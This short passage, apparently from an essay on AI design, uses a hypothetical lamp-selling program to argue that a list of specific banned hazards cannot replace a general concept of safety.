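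That deeper question may arise for a trading program sooner than a person would expect. If its designer lists only fire risk and faulty switches as reasons not to sell a lamp, the list won't cover a lamp that gives off poisonous gas, and the program will again need some concept of safety to rule it out.
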